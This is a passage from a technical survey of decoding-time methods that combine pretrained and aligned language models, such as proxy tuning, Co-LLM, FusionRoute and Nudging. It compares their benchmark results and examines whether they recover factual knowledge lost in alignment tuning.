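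Averaged over the model families and datasets, a large pretrained model with small-scale tuning achieved nearly 70% of the possible gain in factuality, but a smaller gain in helpfulness. A small pretrained model with large-scale tuning mainly improved helpfulness. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that larger-scale pretraining mostly adds knowledge and larger-scale tuning mostly makes answers more helpful.

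The factuality scores depend on GPT-4's ability to spot errors without looking anything up. In a check on 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests that GPT-4 was right about 91% of the time, or less often if it and the annotators sometimes made the same mistake.

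The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that the division is a tendency with large exceptions. They steered pretrained Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters with the tuning of the 7-billion-parameter version and used greedy decoding. The results with the 70B model, in per cent, were:

| System | AlpacaFarm | Maths problems | TruthfulQA, true | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
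| 7B Chat alone | 82.5 | 23.0 | – | 55.9 |
| 70B pretrained | 3.7 | 9.6 | 60.0 | 42.3 |
| 70B with 7B tuning | 88.0 | 32.0 | 92.3 | 59.2 |
| 70B Chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 85.8 | 68.3 |

AlpacaFarm uses open-ended instructions and measures how often GPT-4 prefers a system's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. Moving from 7B Chat to 70B Chat raised the score by 7.9 points. The larger pretrained model accounted for 5.5 of those points without any large-scale tuning, so pretraining scale improved helpfulness considerably in this test. The 13B pretrained model accounted for only 0.9 of the 4.8 points gained by moving from 7B Chat to 13B Chat.

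### Whether proxy tuning preserves knowledge

Proxy tuning scored 6.5 points higher than the chat model of the same size for true answers on TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that combining models during generation may preserve knowledge better than changing a model's parameters.

Their other results suggest a different explanation. The pretrained 70B model was truthful only 60% of the time on its own, so most of the 92.3% must have come from the tuning. Truthfulness kept rising as Liu and colleagues multiplied the tuning change by larger factors, but answers became less informative beyond a factor of 0.4. The words that proxy tuning promoted most often appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". Rejecting a misleading question counts as truthful here, whether or not the model has more factual knowledge. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions,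 where a model must pick an answer, proxy tuning scored 9.1 points below 70B Chat.

TriviaQA tests recall more directly. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on 88,000 trivia questions and applied the resulting change to the larger pretrained models. They compared this with training the larger models themselves, either by updating all parameters or with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer.

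| Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | 36.8% | 45.2% |
| Proxy tuning | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| Updating all parameters | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| LoRA | 66.0% | 75.3% |

The trained 7B model scored 55.8% by itself. Combining it with the 13B pretrained model added almost nothing, while combining it with the 70B model added 6.9 points. Proxy tuning, which combines three models, never beat training the large model directly, and at 70B it scored 12.6 points below a single model tuned with LoRA. Developers who can access the large model's parameters therefore have little reason to choose proxy tuning for factual questions, though LoRA took about 15 times as long to train at 70B as full training did at 7B. LoRA also beat full training, which is consistent with the idea that changing all parameters damages recall.

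Proxy tuning changed the large pretrained model's top-ranked token at 17% of positions on AlpacaFarm and 18% on TruthfulQA, mostly near the start of an answer. Combining the models only for the first few tokens had limited success, because the pretrained model soon began repeating itself endlessly. Despite this risk, *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) combines models only at the start to make answers safer. It mixes the logits of a small aligned model and another model, in several cases a pretrained one, with equal weights for the first 6 or 20 tokens, and the other model then generates the rest alone. It also works when the two models split text into different tokens, whereas proxy tuning requires a shared vocabulary.

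### A separate weight for each token

A fixed weight treats a comma and a surname alike. Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TARo*, train a small network to choose a new weight at every step. The network reads both models' logits and outputs a number α between 0 and 1, and the program combines the models as

s(v) = (1 − α) × s_aligned(v) + α × s_partner(v).

The network is trained on texts with known correct continuations, without labels for which model each token needs. Training adjusts the network so that the combined model gives the actual next token a higher probability. In the Jane Asher example, with the pretrained model as the partner and "Gerald" as the correct token, the loss −log P(Gerald) would be 2.30 at α = 0, 1.34 at α = 0.5 and 0.69 at α = 1. Training would therefore push α towards the pretrained model at positions like this one. An optional penalty discourages α values near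 0.5, which makes the combination behave more like a switch between the two models.

The partner in the actual experiments was a model trained to prefer correct steps in mathematical reasoning. The scores below are accuracy on a set of maths problems, followed by the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, both in per cent:

| System | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | 32.0 / 17.3 | 60.8 / 33.6 |
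| Partner alone | 47.2 / 2.8 | 24.2 / 4.5 |
| Equal weights throughout | 49.2 / 10.8 | 56.4 / 18.9 |
| Learned weight per token | 54.4 / 20.8 | 64.8 / 21.6 |

Learned weights beat equal weights in every comparison. With equal weights, the weak Qwen partner lowered even the maths score below the aligned model's own. But even with learned weights, Qwen's score on AlpacaEval, which measures instruction-following, was still 12 points lower than without a partner.

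In one comparison, a router that chose a weight for each token scored 49.6% on the maths problems, while one that chose a single weight for the whole answer scored 33.2%. The learned weights were higher for the partner on words that structure a solution, such as "Step" and "cases", and higher for the aligned model on words from the problem, such as "students". Routers trained with the small models also improved the maths scores of aligned models with 14 and 70 billion parameters, without retraining.

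Rai and colleagues did not test factual recall or use a pretrained model in the combination. Adapting their method to facts would require training texts with correct names and dates, and the network would have to predict from the logits alone which model is more likely to get a name right. This is hard because the model that is wrong can look more certain, as the aligned model does in the worked example.

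### The cost of running the models together

A combined system is slow if its models run one after another. Liu and colleagues found that proxy tuning took about 2.4 times as long as a directly tuned 13B model and about 1.5 times as long as a 70B one. Running the three models in parallel removed most of the delay but needed three processors instead of one.

Speculative decoding also reduces the waiting time. Usually, a small model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. Mitchell and colleagues had the small tuned model propose tokens for the three-model combination. On the Reddit questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for a 70B model alone. It worked because the small model and the combination agreed on most tokens. In an answer about the calories in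 a cup of cauliflower, one of the few large differences was in the calorie count.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Ensemble*, extend the technique to any combination of models. Let q be the probabilities of the model that proposes a token and r the combined probabilities. The program accepts a proposed token v with probability

min(1, r(v) ÷ q(v)).

After a rejection, the program draws a replacement v with probability proportional to max(0, r(v) − q(v)). In the first Jane Asher table, with the aligned model proposing and the average as the target, the program accepts "Paul" 69% of the time and always accepts the other names. It accepts 75% of all proposals, and after a rejection it draws "Gerald" 80% of the time. "Gerald" therefore appears with probability 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.30, as in the average. The speed-up doesn't change the output probabilities, so it can't improve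 or harm factual accuracy.

For a weighted average, the acceptance rate is at least the proposing model's weight. Fu and colleagues save further time by letting the models take turns proposing and checking tokens. When the checking model accepts every proposal, the same pass also produces one more token, which the other model then checks.

*Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* tested one pair that closely matches a pretrained and an aligned model, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, a chat model made from it. With the two models weighted equally and tokens sampled, the method was 1.41 to 1.58 times as fast as running both models for every token. If running two models of equal size normally takes twice as long as running one, the combination takes about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Across all pairs and tasks, the speed-up ranged from 1.11 to 2.23 times in the version published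 at ICML in 2025.

Speculative decoding normally treats the small model's disagreement with the large one as an error to correct. *Beyond the Target* (2026) instead tries to keep the small model's token when it is better, since the small model is sometimes right where the large one is wrong.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes how to train a single model to reproduce the combined probabilities of a reference model and its aligned version. Generation then takes only the compute of one model, but the trained model also learns the combination's mistakes, including any wrong name to which the aligned model gave a high enough probability that it remained likely after averaging.

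## Co-LLM: learning from data when to call the other model

Researchers can also use a weighted average of two models to train a switch between them. In Co-LLM, a small model learns a task while learning when to let a larger model generate the next token. *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (Shen, Lang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Co-LLM a month after the critical-token method. Co-LLM needs only texts with correct answers, whereas the critical-token classifier learned from millions of labelled tokens.

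Shen and colleagues call the small model that they finetune for each task the "base model", and they call the other model, usually a larger pretrained one, the "assistant". Since "base model" normally means a pretrained model, "finetuned model" and "pretrained model" are clearer names.

### Training without labels for the switch

A training text shows which token comes next but not which model should write it. Shen and colleagues treat the missing choice as a hidden variable and add up both possibilities:

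P = (1 − h) × F + h × G,

where F and G are the probabilities that the finetuned and the pretrained model give to the correct next token, and h is the probability of a hand-over. Training minimizes −Σ log P over all the tokens in the answers.

A single layer computes h from the finetuned model's last internal state, so this router adds almost no computation. By comparison, Jin and colleagues used a classifier with 13 billion parameters. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a software library of 26 methods for combining models, includes a version of Co-LLM that uses a separate small model as the router.

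Training updates the new layer and the finetuned model but not the pretrained model. The pretrained model only has to supply the probability G, so it could run on another company's server, as long as the server returns token probabilities.

Each training step moves the score behind h in proportion to

h × (1 − h) × (G − F) ÷ P.

Only G − F can be negative, so the router learns to hand over to the pretrained model after prefixes where that model gives the correct token more probability, and to stay with the finetuned model where it gives more. The step is larger when P is small, that is, when the two models together give the correct token little probability.

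An example is a training text about Opdualag, a cancer drug whose active ingredients are nivolumab and relatlimab. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

| Correct next token | F | G | h | P | Pretrained model's share of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 12% |
| nivolumab | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 75% |

At "nivolumab", the pretrained model contributes 0.12 of the total 0.16 (75%), although h is 0.20. Training therefore raises h after prefixes like this one. If h reached 0.75, P would rise to 0.46 and the loss at this position would fall from 1.83 to 0.77. At "contains", the pretrained model contributes less than 20% of the total, so training lowers h.

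The rest of P determines how strongly the step trains the finetuned model on the token itself. The strength is 88% of the usual at "contains" but only 25% at "nivolumab", so the finetuned model learns less about the facts it hands over. That could be useful, since Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unfamiliar facts during tuning makes a model less accurate on others. Shen and colleagues' results don't show that handing over difficult tokens reduces hallucination in the finetuned model, though their paper suggests it may. With all calls to the pretrained model blocked, the finetuned model scored 33.0% on school-level maths problems and 32.2% on medical questions, slightly below the 34.5% and 33.0% of a model with ordinary finetuning.

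To initialise the router, Shen and colleagues first label a token as a hand-over if the pretrained model ranks it first and the finetuned model does not. They fit only the new layer to these labels, then discard the labels and train with the formula for P. A version that kept the labels throughout did worse on every task. On the school-level maths problems and the medical questions, that version worked best with a setting that never called the pretrained model.

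### Setting the number of calls

During generation, the program stops averaging and compares h with a threshold. If h is higher, the pretrained model writes the next token. Otherwise, the finetuned model does. Both models decode greedily.

Co-LLM's router chooses between the models before either has proposed a token. Jin and colleagues found that their classifier was more accurate when it judged a token the aligned model had already proposed, especially at the start of a name. But Co-LLM's router uses the internal state from which the finetuned model is about to predict the token, an advantage their classifier lacked.

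Lowering the threshold increases the number of calls. Shen and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the threshold, so they chose it separately for each task and pair of models. They collected the values of h on a validation set, tried thresholds at every tenth percentile of these values and kept the one with the best score. The validation sets had only 20 to 60 questions, so chance could easily have influenced the choice.

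The best thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.80. With the same two Llama models, the best threshold was 0.80 for general instructions and 0.17 for school-level maths, yet at both thresholds the finetuned model called the other model for about a tenth of the tokens. This makes a value of h hard to interpret as a general measure of how much the finetuned model needs help.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change the waiting time. She, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Token Level Routing Inference System for Edge Devices*, ran a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a laptop and let it call a 32-billion-parameter model on a server. They used a different router, which calls the large model when its confidence score for the small one falls below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the system made 14 calls and took 40 seconds to generate an answer of up to 100 tokens. At 0.8, it made 65 calls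 and took 86 seconds. Part of the delay occurred because their software had to reprocess the whole text after each call.

### Results with two sizes of Llama 2

In the experiments closest to switching between a pretrained and an aligned model, Shen and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B and paired it with the pretrained Llama 2 70B. For general instructions, they trained on about 326,000 examples from Tülu 2, an instruction-tuning collection, and tested on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model. They trained separate versions for GSM8K (school-level maths problems), MATH (harder competition problems) and BioASQ (medical questions). All scores are percentages, and the BioASQ score averages four kinds of question.

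| System | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained 70B alone | 11.6 | 13.5 | 2.1 | 30.8 |
| Finetuned 7B alone | 69.3 | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 |
| Co-LLM | 71.9 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 |
| Proxy tuning | 72.3 | 52.5 | 17.3 | 38.1 |
| Finetuned 70B | 78.6 | 52.5 | 11.7 | 35.5 |
| Tokens from the 70B model in Co-LLM | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Co-LLM beat each of its two models on every task, but proxy tuning, which adds the effect of a small model's tuning to the large model's scores, did better on all of them. Co-LLM's advantage is that it makes fewer calls. For a 200-token answer in which the 70B model writes a tenth of the tokens, Co-LLM runs the 7B model 200 times and the 70B model 20 times. Proxy tuning runs the 70B model 200 times and a 7B model 400 times. If compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters, Co-LLM needs about a sixth as much for generation.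 This estimate leaves out the compute the 70B model needs to process the text written since its last call.

Co-LLM made a large gain on maths, answering 21 more of 200 test questions from GSM8K correctly than the finetuned model, a difference of 10.5 points. On AlpacaEval, the finetuned model from Co-LLM scored 70.6% without making any calls. The calls added only 1.3 points, or about ten of the 805 prompts, which could be chance. The result is still encouraging for instruction-following, because the pretrained model could write a tenth of the tokens without lowering the score, even though it won only 11.6% of comparisons by itself.

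The results depended heavily on which model generated each token. When Shen and colleagues picked one of the two models at random for each token, the AlpacaEval score fell to 46.3% and the GSM8K score to 17.0%. When they ran both models at every step and kept the token from whichever model gave its own choice a higher probability, the scores were 64.1% and 38.0%. Co-LLM scored higher on both with far fewer calls.

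### Models trained on maths and medicine

Co-LLM can also call a model from a specialized field. Shen and colleagues used Llemma 34B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, and Meditron 70B, which had extra pretraining on medical texts. The finetuned model was again Llama 2 7B.

| System | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized model alone | 14.5 | 6.3 | 33.7 |
| Finetuned 7B alone | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 |
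| Co-LLM | 43.5 | 24.5 | 35.6 |
| Proxy tuning with a general 7B model | 30.0 | 20.9 | 31.3 |
| Proxy tuning with a specialized 7B model | 58.5 | 23.7 | 35.6 |

Proxy tuning did worse than Co-LLM when its small models were general Llama models. Unlike Co-LLM, proxy tuning assumes that tuning would change the large model's predictions in the same way as the small model's, which is less plausible if the two models were trained on different texts. With a specialized small model, however, proxy tuning matched or outperformed Co-LLM on two of the three tests.

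The maths model Llemma 7B, finetuned on the same problems and used alone, scored 43.5% on GSM8K and 23.5% on MATH, almost the same as Co-LLM with a finetuned Llama 7B and Llemma 34B. A developer who can finetune a specialized model may therefore not need a second model.

Part of the gain on MATH probably came from getting Llemma to answer in a usable form. Llemma wrote about 80% of the tokens there, but scored only 6.3% by itself. In one example, the task was to evaluate a³ · a² at a = 5, which gives 3,125. The finetuned model alone answered 125. When Llemma wrote 40% or 90% of the tokens, the answer was correct. When Llemma wrote all of them, the output began to repeat the instructions for solving the problem.

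On GSM8K, MATH and BioASQ, validation scores peaked when Co-LLM called the other model for only some of the tokens, and fell as that share approached zero or 100%. The best share differs even between similar problems. For a question about the centre of an ellipse, the answer was wrong when Llemma generated 40% of the tokens and correct when it generated 80%. The working at 80% still contained a false equation, but this did not affect the score, which depends only on the final answer.

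Shen and colleagues also tried a finetuned Mistral 7B, which scored 51.0% on GSM8K and 13.9% on MATH. Calls to Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, raised these scores to 57.0% and 20.0%.

### Whether Co-LLM recovers facts

The individual examples look much like those of the critical-token method. Asked about the ingredients of Opdualag, the finetuned Llama made factual mistakes. When Meditron supplied the tokens at those positions, the answer correctly named nivolumab and relatlimab. For a question about extinct bears, the finetuned Llama 7B wrote the outline of a list and the pretrained Llama 70B filled in the facts. *Enhancing LLM collaboration for smarter, more efficient solutions*, an MIT article by Shipps, gives the year a species died out as an example of such a fact. Nobody programmed the router to look for names and dates, so it must have learned from the training texts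 that the finetuned model does badly on them.

The test scores give much less reason to think that Co-LLM improves factual recall. BioASQ includes 93 questions that ask for a single item, such as a disease, a gene or a number. The finetuned Llama 7B answered 22 correctly on its own, 23 with calls to the pretrained Llama 70B, and 20 with calls to Meditron 70B. Proxy tuning with the Llama models answered 27 correctly. These differences are all small enough to be chance, so Shen and colleagues show at most that Co-LLM does better on other kinds of medical question. Scores on list questions rose from 13.8% to 18.0% with Llama 70B and 18.6% with Meditron, and scores on yes-or-no questions rose from 76.5% to 82.7% and 81.5%, respectively.

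The tests also don't isolate what a model loses in alignment. The pretrained model was usually five to ten times larger than the finetuned one or had been trained on more text about the subject, so it may have supplied facts that the finetuned model never learned. A direct test would pair a model with its own pretrained version, as Jin and colleagues did. Because Co-LLM's router learns from the difference between G and F, it should rarely call a pretrained model that has learned no more than the finetuned one.

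### Hand-overs that don't help

Many calls add computation without improving the answer, because the pretrained model writes the same token that the finetuned model would have written. The training formula helps to explain why these calls happen. If the finetuned model gives the correct token a probability of 0.80 and the pretrained model gives it 0.95, training raises h, even though greedy decoding would produce the same token from either model.

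Other calls to the pretrained model make the text worse. That model wasn't trained to follow instructions, and the finetuned model can't take back a token once it is in the text. Shen and colleagues show a recipe for kubdari, a Georgian dish, in which the ingredients turn into an endless series of chopped herbs. A single bad token can start such a pattern. They propose adding a way to go back and replace a token when the pretrained model makes a mistake.

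Training also considers each token separately, with the correct text before it. During generation, that earlier text may already contain errors. In *CITER*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize Co-LLM for ignoring how a choice affects later tokens. In their example, Co-LLM called the large model for the word "the" but left the next word to the small model, which wrote "morning", the first error in the response. Co-LLM later also left the phrase "afternoon meal" to the small model, and this made the final answer wrong.

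CITER chooses the small model if that model predicts the correct token, and the large model if only the large one does. If both are wrong, CITER uses the small model's token, completes the answer and checks whether it is right. This step takes more computation, but only 10 to 20% of tokens need it. With Qwen 2 models of 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, CITER matched Co-LLM's accuracy with up to 27% less computation, or achieved up to 17% higher accuracy with the same amount. These are the best results from five tests of maths, science and general knowledge. With Llama 3.1 models, the largest gain in accuracy was 5%.

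Choosing between two models doesn't help when both are wrong. If the finetuned model ranks "Paul" first and the pretrained model ranks "John" first, a switch with greedy decoding can't output "Gerald", even if both models rank it a close second.

### FusionRoute: adding the router's own predictions

FusionRoute gets around this limit with a router that is itself a full language model. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FUSIONROUTE*, use it to combine three models of equal size that specialize in maths, programming and following instructions. For each token, the router selects one specialist and adds its own log-probabilities to those of the specialist:

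log P(v) = log P_router(v) + log P_specialist(v) + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the same as multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling. With invented numbers for the name of Jane Asher's husband, the result could be:

| Token | Specialist | Router | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gerald | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| John | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

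Neither model ranks "Gerald" first, but both assign it a high probability, so it has the highest product. If neither model had learned the name, multiplying their probabilities would not produce it.

The router starts as a copy of the instruction specialist, and its training has two stages. In the first, it learns from 200,000 examples to predict the next token and to select a specialist. It learns the selection only at positions where the specialists' top predictions differ. The specialists usually agree on tokens such as a comma or the word "of", and the many positions like these would outweigh the informative ones. This rule also removes Co-LLM's incentive to hand over a token that both models would write.

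The second stage trains the router to correct the specialists. It uses 100,000 pairs of better and worse answers, mixed with ordinary examples so that the router keeps its ability to select. This training changes the router's predictions little when the selected specialist already clearly favours the better answer, and more when it doesn't. The specialists stay fixed throughout.

### The argument against choosing among fixed models

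Xiong and colleagues also argue mathematically that selection alone is not enough. Suppose an answer earns points for each of its T tokens. If, after every possible prefix, at least one specialist proposes a token that loses at most Δ points compared with the best choice, a perfect router loses at most T × Δ points in total. But these prefixes include strange half-sentences that never appear in the training data, and we can't expect to have a good specialist for every one.

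A more realistic assumption is that a good specialist exists for every prefix that can still lead to a good answer. Xiong and colleagues prove that this assumption doesn't guarantee a good result. In the example they construct, all choices in the first half of an answer look equally promising because an ideal writer could continue well from any of them, but the specialists can finish well after only one sequence of choices. With three specialists and a 20-token answer, the first half has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. For any router, there is a version of the problem where it has at most a 1 in 59,049 chance of finding the right sequence and an expected score of at most 12 points out of 20.

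A factual answer can run into the same difficulty when a prefix looks harmless but neither model can complete it correctly. After "She married the", an ideal writer could continue with "cartoonist Gerald Scarfe", but two fixed models might both write "singer" and then name the wrong man.

The theorem describes a worst case, so it doesn't show how often selection fails in practice. A real router also takes the text as input and may detect a risky sentence because it resembles others in its training data. The corresponding guarantee for FusionRoute relies on the strong assumption that the combined predictions of the router and the best specialist already nearly match those of an ideal writer. The proof explains why adding predictions can help, but training has to make those predictions good enough.

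### What FusionRoute gained

The main test used specialists based on Llama 3.1 8B. MBPP and HumanEval test programming, MATH500 is a selection of competition problems, and IFEval tests instruction-following. Scores are percentages.

| System | GSM8K | MATH500 | MBPP | HumanEval | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 86 | 36 | 23 | 37 | 31 | 42.6 |
| Programming specialist | 52 | 15 | 34 | 66 | 48 | 43.0 |
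| Instruction specialist | 74 | 27 | 36 | 52 | 67 | 51.2 |
| One model with the same training data | 75 | 26 | 36 | 58 | 72 | 53.6 |
| Selection only | 82 | 32 | 26 | 56 | 65 | 52.2 |
| FusionRoute | 82 | 33 | 36 | 63 | 69 | 56.6 |

Adding the router's predictions raised the average by 4.4 points over selection alone. Nearly all of the gain came from programming and instruction-following, while the maths scores hardly changed. The selection-only version also skipped the second stage of training, so some of the gain may come from that stage.

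The best alternative to FusionRoute was a single model with the same training and no specialists. FusionRoute's average was 3.0 points higher, but its IFEval score was 3 points lower, so the specialists helped with maths and programming but may have hurt instruction-following. With 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, FusionRoute averaged 42.6%, compared with 39.4% for the single model and 38.4% for selection alone.

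FusionRoute runs two models for each token, the router and one specialist, and keeps all four models in memory. Co-LLM can write most of an answer with its small model alone. Xiong and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly, and they tested neither factual recall nor a pretrained model without instruction tuning. If a pretrained model replaced a specialist, the router's own predictions might keep the answer on the question. But the router would be an aligned model, and if it had learned to rank a correct name low, multiplying in its probabilities could also prevent that name from being chosen.

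## Nudging: the pretrained model writes and a small aligned model steps in

In the critical-token method, the aligned model writes about nine tokens in ten. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) reverses the roles. A large pretrained model writes most of the answer, and a small aligned model supplies a word wherever the large one is uncertain how to continue. The method's main purpose is to save developers from aligning every size of model separately. It could also protect factual recall, since the model that has stored more facts writes by default.

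### Where the two models disagree

Fei and colleagues repeated Lin and colleagues' token comparison with Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B, using 200 questions each from a maths set, a knowledge test and a collection of open-ended instructions. They call a position alignment-related if the pretrained model ranks the aligned model's token fourth or lower, which Lin and colleagues call a shifted position.

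They then compared these positions with the pretrained model's certainty, the probability of its most likely token. When certainty was below 0.1, the two models' first choices differed over 90% of the time. For Llama 2 70B on maths, fewer than 15% of all positions had a certainty below 0.5, but these included over 90% of the alignment-related ones. A certainty threshold therefore finds most of the large disagreements without a trained classifier. But if 8% of positions are alignment-related, about the share that Lin and colleagues found, up to half of the positions it flags are not alignment-related.

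The method also needs a small aligned model that can stand in for a large one. At the alignment-related positions, Fei and colleagues counted how often the large aligned model's first choice was among the small one's top three:

| Questions | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 82.6% | 87.6% | 38.0% |
| Knowledge | 65.4% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| Instructions | 69.7% | 59.6% | 46.9% |

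For Llama and Gemma, the small model substitutes well on maths but less well on knowledge questions. In the OLMo family, the small model usually picks a different token.

### The algorithm

Nudging has one main setting, the threshold γ, and needs no training. Generation repeats three steps:

1. The large pretrained model computes its probabilities for the next token. If the highest is at least γ, the program adds that token and repeats this step.
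2. If the highest is below γ, the small aligned model receives the question and the partial answer in its own chat format, and writes up to 16 tokens.
3. If the small model ends its text within those tokens, the program adds all of them and the answer is complete. Otherwise, the program keeps only the first word and returns to step 1.

The small model thus decides when to stop, which pretrained models do badly. Fei and colleagues used a γ of 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other two families on the standard tests, and found that results changed little for values between 0.2 and 0.5. To limit repetition, the program discards any passage of more than 16 tokens from the large model that already appears in the answer, then calls the small model.

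The program inserts whole words because fragments caused errors. Llama 2 Chat often began its answers to maths questions with "Sure", and the large model then turned this into "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. The program now takes everything up to the first space, so it inserts "Sure," with the comma. Whole words also let models from different families work together, because each model can split the word into its own tokens.

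In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 of them get called back, and the model must work out how many did not make the cut. Llama 2 70B by itself gave a wrong number without showing any working. With nudging, the large model was uncertain at the start, so Llama 2 13B Chat supplied "Sure," and "I'd". The large model continued until its certainty fell again, and the small one supplied "So," and "let's", a phrase that often introduces a calculation. The large model then worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17.

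### Results on standard tests

Fei and colleagues tested the method on eleven sets of questions with known answers, using greedy decoding and no worked examples. These include the maths problems of GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The large and small models had 70 and 7 billion parameters for Llama 2, 27 and 2 billion for Gemma 2, 7 and 1 billion for OLMo, and 70 and 8 billion for Llama 3. All scores are percentages.

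| Test | Family | Large pretrained | Small aligned | Large aligned | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | Llama 2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| | Gemma 2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| | OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 10.0 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| | Gemma 2 | 6.7 | 63.8 | 85.4 | 74.6 |
| | OLMo | 18.8 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 24.2 |
| | Llama 3 | 39.7 | 73.3 | 82.8 | 68.5 |
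| MMLU | Llama 2 | 26.6 | 40.9 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| | Gemma 2 | 17.7 | 57.5 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| | OLMo | 22.5 | 31.6 | 49.8 | 41.3 |
| | Llama 3 | 57.9 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 66.2 |

In the three older families, the combination did far better on average than either model alone. Its lead over Llama 2 70B Chat comes from two artificial tasks, joining the last letters of words and tracking a coin that people may or may not flip. On the coin task, the chat model tended to answer that the chance was 50%. Without those two tasks, the chat model leads by 61.6 to 60.0. With OLMo, nudging's lead over the aligned model similarly depends on one set of arithmetic problems, where nudging scored 71.1 and the aligned model 32.8.

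Nudging also beat proxy tuning and averaging the two models' probabilities on a sample of up to 200 questions per task. With Llama 2, the average scores were 58.0 for nudging, 53.2 for proxy tuning and 48.0 for probability averaging. However, Fei and colleagues ran reduced versions of the other two methods, using only each model's 100 most likely tokens for proxy tuning and only the top five for averaging.

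Llama 3 is the exception. Nudging scored about five points lower on GSM8K than the small aligned model alone, and also did worse on several other tasks. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Meta's training of Llama 3 after pretraining, which also strengthened skills such as maths and coding. The small aligned model therefore has abilities that the large pretrained one lacks, and nudging makes little use of them because the pretrained model does most of the writing. Recent assistants have usually had extensive training of this kind, so Llama 3 may be a better guide to current models than the three families in the main results.

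### Knowledge questions

The MMLU scores show how much of the large model's knowledge reaches the answer. A useful measure is how far nudging closes the gap between the small and the large aligned model:

(nudging − small aligned) ÷ (large aligned − small aligned).

It closed the whole gap for Llama 2, about half of it for Gemma 2 and OLMo, and a tenth for Llama 3.

The pretrained models' low scores are a poor measure of what they have learned. Gemma 2 27B scored lower on MMLU than random guessing among four options would. Asked which of four people was an entrepreneur, it extended the list with Richard Branson, Steve Jobs and dozens of others instead of choosing one.

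A fairer comparison gives the pretrained model a few-shot prompt. With three worked examples, following Lin and colleagues, Llama 2 70B scored 63.9% on MMLU and 81.2% on a set of science questions, compared with 57.4% and 75.9% with nudging. Gemma 2 27B also did slightly better with the prompt, by 3.6 and 1.2 points. On these two tests, a fixed prompt recovered more of the pretrained Llama's knowledge than a second model did. But on yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, which also need knowledge, the prompted Llama scored 45.0% and the nudged one 60.0%, and over all eleven tasks nudging led by 11.3 points. The weaker OLMo model gained little from the prompt and did much better with nudging.

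A test across model families gives the best evidence that the large model supplies the knowledge. When Llama 2 7B Chat nudged Gemma 2 27B, the pair scored 67.0% on a sample of MMLU. With Gemma's own small aligned model, which is far better at MMLU by itself, the score was only slightly higher, at 68.5%. If the small model had often decided the answers, replacing it with a weaker one should have lowered the score much more. Fei and colleagues also found that enlarging the small model helped only marginally, while enlarging the pretrained model helped substantially.

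### Instructions and safety

Nudging keeps much of the aligned model's manner even though the pretrained model writes most of the text. When GPT-4 rated answers to Lin and colleagues' collection of open-ended instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, the nudged models scored about as well as the aligned ones on all five. For Llama 2 and OLMo, adding the large pretrained model also improved the factuality rating, though GPT-4 judged factuality without looking anything up.

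GPT-4 also rated how safely each system handled malicious requests, on a scale from 1 to 5. The pretrained Llama 2 70B scored 3.51 and Gemma 2 27B scored 1.97. With nudging, they scored 5.00 and 4.95, compared with 5.00 for the aligned models. Fei and colleagues left out OLMo because its small aligned model was less safe than its large pretrained one, so the small model's words were very unlikely to help.

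In some printed answers, the nudged model reverts to pretrained behavior and keeps writing after it has answered. The nudged OLMo correctly answered a question about what Americans write letters in, then invented a second question about the number of letters in the English alphabet and answered that too. A nudged Gemma refused to explain how to kill a person, then repeated the user's question and refused again. The extra text doesn't change whether the answers are correct or safe, but a user would notice it.

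An inserted word can also make the large model fail to follow an instruction. A user asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Llama 2 70B alone produced a string of Y words, such as "young, yummy, yogic", before repeating itself. The nudged output introduced such a sentence but then gave "You are a helpful assistant." According to Fei and colleagues, the inserted word "You" led the large model to break the rule. They did not run IFEval, which would have measured how often such failures happen.

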